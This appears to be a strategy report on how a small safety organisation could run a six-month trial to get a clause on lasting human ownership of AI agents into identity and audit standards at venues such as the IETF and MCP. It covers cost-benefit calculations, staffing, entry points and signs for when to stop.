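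*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) separates the value of perfect information from the value of a particular study, which may be small or biased. Perfect information about the venue is worth 27.5 − 5 = 22.5 millionths, so the participant could reasonably spend up to 1.1 person-years to get it. A real trial can mislead, though. Maintainers may discuss a proposal seriously for ten weeks and drop it in the eleventh, or ignore it because they are busy with a release.

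Suppose the trial gives the right answer 80% of the time for both kinds of venue. Out of 100 participants, 25 face a responsive venue, and 20 of them rightly commit. The other 75 face an unresponsive one, and 15 of them commit by mistake. The average gain is

(20 × 110 − 15 × 30) / 100 − 4 = 13.5 millionths

| How often the trial is right | Gain over the benchmark (millionths) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 23.5 |
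| 90% | 18.5 |
| 80% | 13.5 |
| 70% | 8.5 |
| 60% | 3.5 |
| No trial, commit at once | 5 |

A trial that is right less than about 63% of the time is worse than committing at once, because it takes ten weeks and still leads many people to the wrong choice.

Perfect reliability is the most generous assumption in the calculation, but there are others. Real venues don't fall into just two kinds, and a participant who leaves a job for ten weeks may not be able to return to it. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out anything useful the participant does during the trial, such as finding a flaw in a draft.

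It also assumes that waiting doesn't reduce Δp. If a group settles its charter during those ten weeks, Δp may be lower by the time the participant commits. A perfectly reliable trial would still be better than immediate commitment until Δp in a responsive venue fell from 0.15 to about 0.076.

The trial also doesn't measure s. If a working clause would remove less than about 0.4% of the total risk, the trial isn't worth the effort, however accurate it is, because even a responsive venue would be worth too little. The participant can estimate s separately, for example by going through past incidents and judging which ones the clause would have stopped or shortened. That takes a few days and doesn't require joining anything, so it should come before the trial.

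## Choose the people, the moment of entry and the stopping point

A ten-week trial is about 50 working days. Most of them should go to a protocol or identity engineer, because somebody has to write text that other engineers will accept. A reasonable split is 30 days for the engineer, ten for a coordinator, six for a policy specialist and four for a safety researcher. Spreading these days over six months makes sense, since maintainers and chairs take weeks to answer and few people can leave a job for ten weeks.

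### What each person does in a month

With about five days a month, the engineer can write or revise a page of specification, keep a small prototype working, answer objections and review somebody else's draft. Reviewing is how newcomers get others to listen to them. Eastlake (2005), in *How to Gain Prominence and Influence in Standards Organizations*, advises them to volunteer for drudgery such as taking notes or rewriting an unclear passage, and warns them not to promise more than they can do. This is one experienced engineer's advice, which the IETF published without endorsing, but it fits the finding that most new RFC authors had a veteran as co-author.

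The safety researcher has less than a day a month for this work and shouldn't need to attend meetings. Reviewing a whole draft could take a week, so the coordinator sends the two relevant pages with a specific question, such as "Could an agent use this field to pass as somebody else's?", and takes the answer back to the group. Cihon suggested this sort of arrangement, with dedicated staff channeling researchers' expertise. He gave Tony Barrett's work on NIST's risk framework as an example of one person doing it for the wider community.

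The coordinator also follows the other venues so the engineer can ignore them. A digest from the Internet Society helps by picking out IETF sessions and explaining why people interested in policy might care about them. The coordinator spends the rest of their time recording what the team proposed, who replied and what changed.

The policy specialist looks for a buyer who will require the clause. The World Bank, for example, uses international standards when setting procurement requirements, according to Biometric Update. One day a month is enough to find out what a few such buyers would accept, but not to get a rule changed.

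One person can fill two of these roles, and a policy specialist could often coordinate as well. A team without an engineer should probably answer consultations or work on procurement instead.

### Getting a hearing

Joining the IETF is easy. It has no membership, fees or application, according to Gondwana's *IETF Guide* (2026). An IETF programme pairs newcomers with experienced participants. Travel matters less than it used to. Agreements reached at a meeting become decisions only after they go to the mailing list, according to the IETF's slides for new participants. *A Guide to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF)* (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2023) covers the barriers that public-interest advocates face there.

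Influence takes longer to earn. Eastlake says newcomers shouldn't expect it overnight. Six months is probably too short to earn much, so the trial needs an ally who already has some standing. Eastlake also tells people to learn which rules a group really follows. Someone who uses a little-known rule to override custom may win the point, but will almost certainly find the next one harder to win. People from policy or law may be especially tempted to do this.

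### What can change at each stage

The costs in the table are rough judgements for one clause.

| Point of entry | What can still change | Cost in time | Main skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Whether the group may work on the subject at all | 5 to 10 days over two to six months | Coordination, with an engineer for the wording |
| First draft | The design, and what implementers must do | 20 to 40 days over six months or more | Engineering |
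| Final review | Errors and unclear wording, seldom new features | 2 to 5 days | Engineering, with a threat check |
| Reference implementation and conformance tests | What developers copy, and which omissions a test catches | 10 to 30 days | Engineering |
| Procurement rules | What one buyer demands | 10 to 20 days per buyer, plus a long wait | Policy |

The charter is the easiest place to get a subject admitted, but the opportunity can be short. According to the IETF's record, the proponents of agentproto filed their first request on 17 May 2026, only 67 days before the Vienna session. The proponents of AUDIT, the proposed IETF group on audit records, asked for comments on their first charter within days because a deadline was close, then had to wait until November for their session. McFadden writes in *About the BoFs at IETF 120* that the bar for getting a session is very high, which is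 why many proposals begin in side meetings.

A session meant to form a group has to show a tight scope (IETF, 2026), so anyone who arrives with extra topics is at a disadvantage. Ted Hardie had more success in Vienna by redescribing the work. He suggested that the group deal with how context passes between parties instead of creating a new session layer, and Jonathan Rosenberg adopted the idea before the meeting ended. Hardie has decades of experience at the IETF, so a newcomer would do well to try such a suggestion on an ally first. The IETF also asks the public for comments by a set date before it approves a charter, as *WG Review* (IETF, 2026) did for an unrelated group.

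Clauses become requirements or options in the first draft. For instance, AUDIT's first architecture draft has optional attestation, which is signed evidence about the software that produced a record. The IETF text links to a public issue tracker, so an engineer could ask there to make attestation mandatory when an agent moves money or deletes data. The request would take an afternoon to write, but getting it accepted might take months.

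Most people want to finish by the time a draft reaches final review, which usually lasts two weeks for a working group's document at the IETF. A reviewer can still delay a draft that lets an agent act without identifying its owner, but has little chance of adding an identification requirement if the group never discussed one.

Writing code is the best way in for someone without a reputation. The IETF runs a free hackathon, open to everyone, on the weekend before its meetings, and the IETF (2024) notes that these events are popular with new participants. World Wide Agentic Web's *The Open Agentic Web Challenge* (2026) is a contest for open agent components, including ones for identity and governance, that runs until 11 January 2027. The prize fund is only $13,000, but the contest would give a prototype a deadline and an audience. Conformance tests are less glamorous than prototypes but probably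 more useful, because they show when a company has left out a clause of the standard.

Procurement comes last in the table, but it can start early because a buyer can ask for a result, such as a named owner for every agent, before any standard defines how to provide one. The World Bank urges governments to pilot one transaction, from granting authority to withdrawing it. A policy specialist could ask an agency running such a pilot to measure how quickly the withdrawal takes effect.

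### Where to enter in December 2026

For a clause on lasting ownership, the open venues differ a good deal.

| Venue | What is open | Prospects for the clause |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's group on agent identity | First draft, since the group is still forming | Best first choice |
| AUDIT | Charter | Good, if the team finds an ally there |
| agentproto | Depends on its current status | Weak, because it leaves identity to other groups |
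| DAWN | Drafts on discovery | Poor, because its charter excludes managing identities |
| Personal Agent Protocol | Additions to version 1.0 | Good only if Meta, Sierra or a large partner wants it |
| ITU focus group | Use cases from public services | Slow, but a job for a policy specialist |
| NIST | Baseline requirements | Worth a written submission |

MCP's identity group comes first because it is about to choose its tokens. The maintainers locked the text of the July release ten weeks ahead. If they do the same for the March release, they will lock it around 20 January. Somebody who starts in December is likely to miss that release, and should aim to get text into the group's working text and a later release.

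AUDIT is the best alternative. In the session request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) wanted records to show who initiated an action and under what authority. Adding a lasting owner to those records would be a small change. Pamela Dingle, who raised revocation in Vienna, is one of the three proponents. In its agenda for November, the IETF barred presentations of solution drafts but set aside time for three use cases: an end user, a company's cloud services, and audio and text. Going by their titles, none is about finding the owner of an unknown agent. The attack on Hugging Face would make a good fourth use case, and writing it up would take two or three days.

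The Personal Agent Protocol shows how quickly a company-led standard can move past the stages when it is easiest to influence. According to Fullstory's *Agent Identification Is a Stopgap. Agent Experience Is the Work*, Meta and Sierra released version 1.0 on 13 November, weeks after their first draft, and Shopify has already enabled it for every merchant on its platform. Fullstory sells website analytics and has an interest in presenting agent identity as nearly solved. Even so, anyone who planned to comment on the draft after Christmas is too late. The Paypers reported that finer limits on specific actions might come later, so it may still be possible to influence how the protocol handles permissions.

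The ITU group meets in Geneva on 26 and 27 January 2027 and wants one-page use cases from governments. A safety organisation could help a government agency write one, but should leave attending the meetings to others.

### When anyone can produce a draft

AI tools already do some of this work, including compiling the draft minutes of the Vienna meeting. But two people still took notes during the meeting, and according to the IETF's text, the chairs remained responsible for the final version. The tool seems to have saved the chairs some writing without reducing the time they spent listening and checking.

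Eastlake points out that whoever keeps the record gets to say what happened. In Vienna both note-takers, Kehan Yao of China Mobile and Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, had also presented the case for the new group. There is no sign that they slanted the notes, but a newcomer who volunteers for this job gains some influence over the record. If AI tools take over note-taking completely, newcomers will lose one of the easier ways to become useful.

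In the trial, a model helps the coordinator most, because it can search months of mailing-list messages for mentions of ownership. The engineer can use one to build a prototype faster and to look for ways around the clause. This might make 50 days of work equivalent to 60 or 70, but other people won't reply any sooner.

Everybody else has the same AI tools. Most of the roughly 650 responses to NIST's paper on agent identity came with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update. If 400 of them had 30 pages each, someone reading 200 pages a day would need 60 working days to read all 12,000 pages. Nobody has shown how much of this material AI wrote, but easier writing can only increase the volume.

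Suppose a working group's reviewers can read 20 drafts carefully between meetings. If 200 arrive, they will probably pick drafts from people they know or from companies that have promised to build the result. So as drafts become easier to write, having an ally will matter more and a stranger's clever document will matter less. Prototypes will also impress people less once anyone can generate one in a day, so code will need to be running in a real service to impress them. A newcomer who posts long generated messages will do even worse, since Eastlake found that people soon stop listening to anyone who speaks on every issue.

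### A six-month trial

The trial should have one venue, one clause and one named implementer who supports it. The clause could require an agent's identifier to lead to a person or organisation that stays responsible for the agent's actions for at least a year after the agent's credentials expire. The responsible party's name needn't be public, as long as a service the agent harms can obtain it.

The ally should work for a company that receives agents, such as a bank, a shop or a code host, and have the authority to ship code. An engineer who likes the idea but can't get it into a product doesn't count as an ally.

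Before proposing anything, the team writes down its forecast. It might estimate a 10% chance that by 31 May 2027 the identity group's text will require a lasting owner without the team's involvement, and a 25% chance with it. Two or three experienced participants should also estimate the chance without the team, since the team has a reason to set that number low. The team then publishes all the estimates. Cihon urged people to be open about their standards work partly because researchers have so little data on whether it succeeds.

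If the team starts in December, it can publish a page of text and a prototype by the end of January. In February and March it deals with objections, and the researcher does the threat check. If the team has no ally by the end of February, it should stop, which saves roughly half the budget. In April it asks the maintainers directly whether they will accept the clause, because otherwise a proposal can stay under discussion indefinitely. In May somebody who did none of the work, preferably the funder, compares the result with the forecast.

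| Subject | Sign to continue | Sign to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The clause is in the group's own draft as a requirement | It is in an appendix, or optional with no test |
| Implementers | A company gives a release date | Several companies are "interested" |
| Scope | The charter or work plan mentions ownership | The group sends the subject elsewhere, and so does the next group |
| Other people's work | Experts doubt that it would have happened anyway | A large vendor is already drafting the same clause |

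The last sign to stop will feel like success, and it may be good for the world. But the team would add little by spending its remaining days on the same clause, so it can hand over its notes and pick a more neglected one.

Friendly replies are the easiest sign to misread. Say there is a 25% chance that the venue is responsive. Friendly replies come 90% of the time in a responsive venue and 70% of the time in an unresponsive one, while an implementer commits 60% and 10% of the time. If these signs are independent, a team that gets friendly replies but no implementer should put the chance of a responsive venue at

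(0.25 × 0.9 × 0.4) / (0.25 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 16%

Under the payoffs assumed earlier, the two-year project is worth doing only if its chance of success is above about 21%. The chance is lower than that without a commitment from an implementer, so the team should stop. If an implementer commits, the chance rises to 72%. These inputs are guesses, but friendly replies are weak evidence as long as people are polite about proposals they don't intend to build.

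A team that stops should say so on the mailing list and offer its text and tests to anyone who wants them. Eastlake thinks the worst thing a volunteer can do is miss a commitment without warning, and the team may want to return later to propose another clause.

### How the work goes wrong

The most common failure is probably attending meetings without contributing text. The IETF holds three week-long meetings a year, according to ECNL (2025), a European non-profit law centre. Attending two would take ten of the trial's 50 days before anyone wrote anything. The warning sign is a progress report that lists meetings and contacts but doesn't quote any sentence that changed.

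Optional clauses are harder to recognize as failures because they look like results. A group can accept almost anything as an option to be agreeable. If a product could ignore the clause without failing a test, the team should count the clause as rejected when it scores its forecast.

Teams tend to spread over too many venues for good reasons, since work on identity is divided among several groups. The ITU's security study group alone has 25 work items on AI agents, up from eight a year earlier. A coordinator can watch many of them, but once the engineer has drafts open in three places, each will probably get a day or two a month, and other participants will notice the late replies. The team can avoid this by closing one piece of work before opening another.

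Senior researchers get drawn into procedure when a group treats them as its safety expert. They join a call to answer one question and are still there a month later, debating the definition of an agent. The first sign is the extra time on their calendars, so once a researcher has used the four budgeted days, the coordinator should need the funder's agreement to ask for a fifth.

Finally, a safety organisation can end up endorsing a weak specification. In the chat at DAWN's Vienna session, Eric Rescorla complained that the group was going to solve the really easy problem and had no plan for anything difficult. An easy standard can still be useful, but customers may overestimate it if a well-known safety group is listed as a supporter. The warning sign is a request to join a press release while the clause is still under discussion. The organisation should refuse until the clause is mandatory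 and has a test, and any later statement should name the harms that the specification doesn't address.
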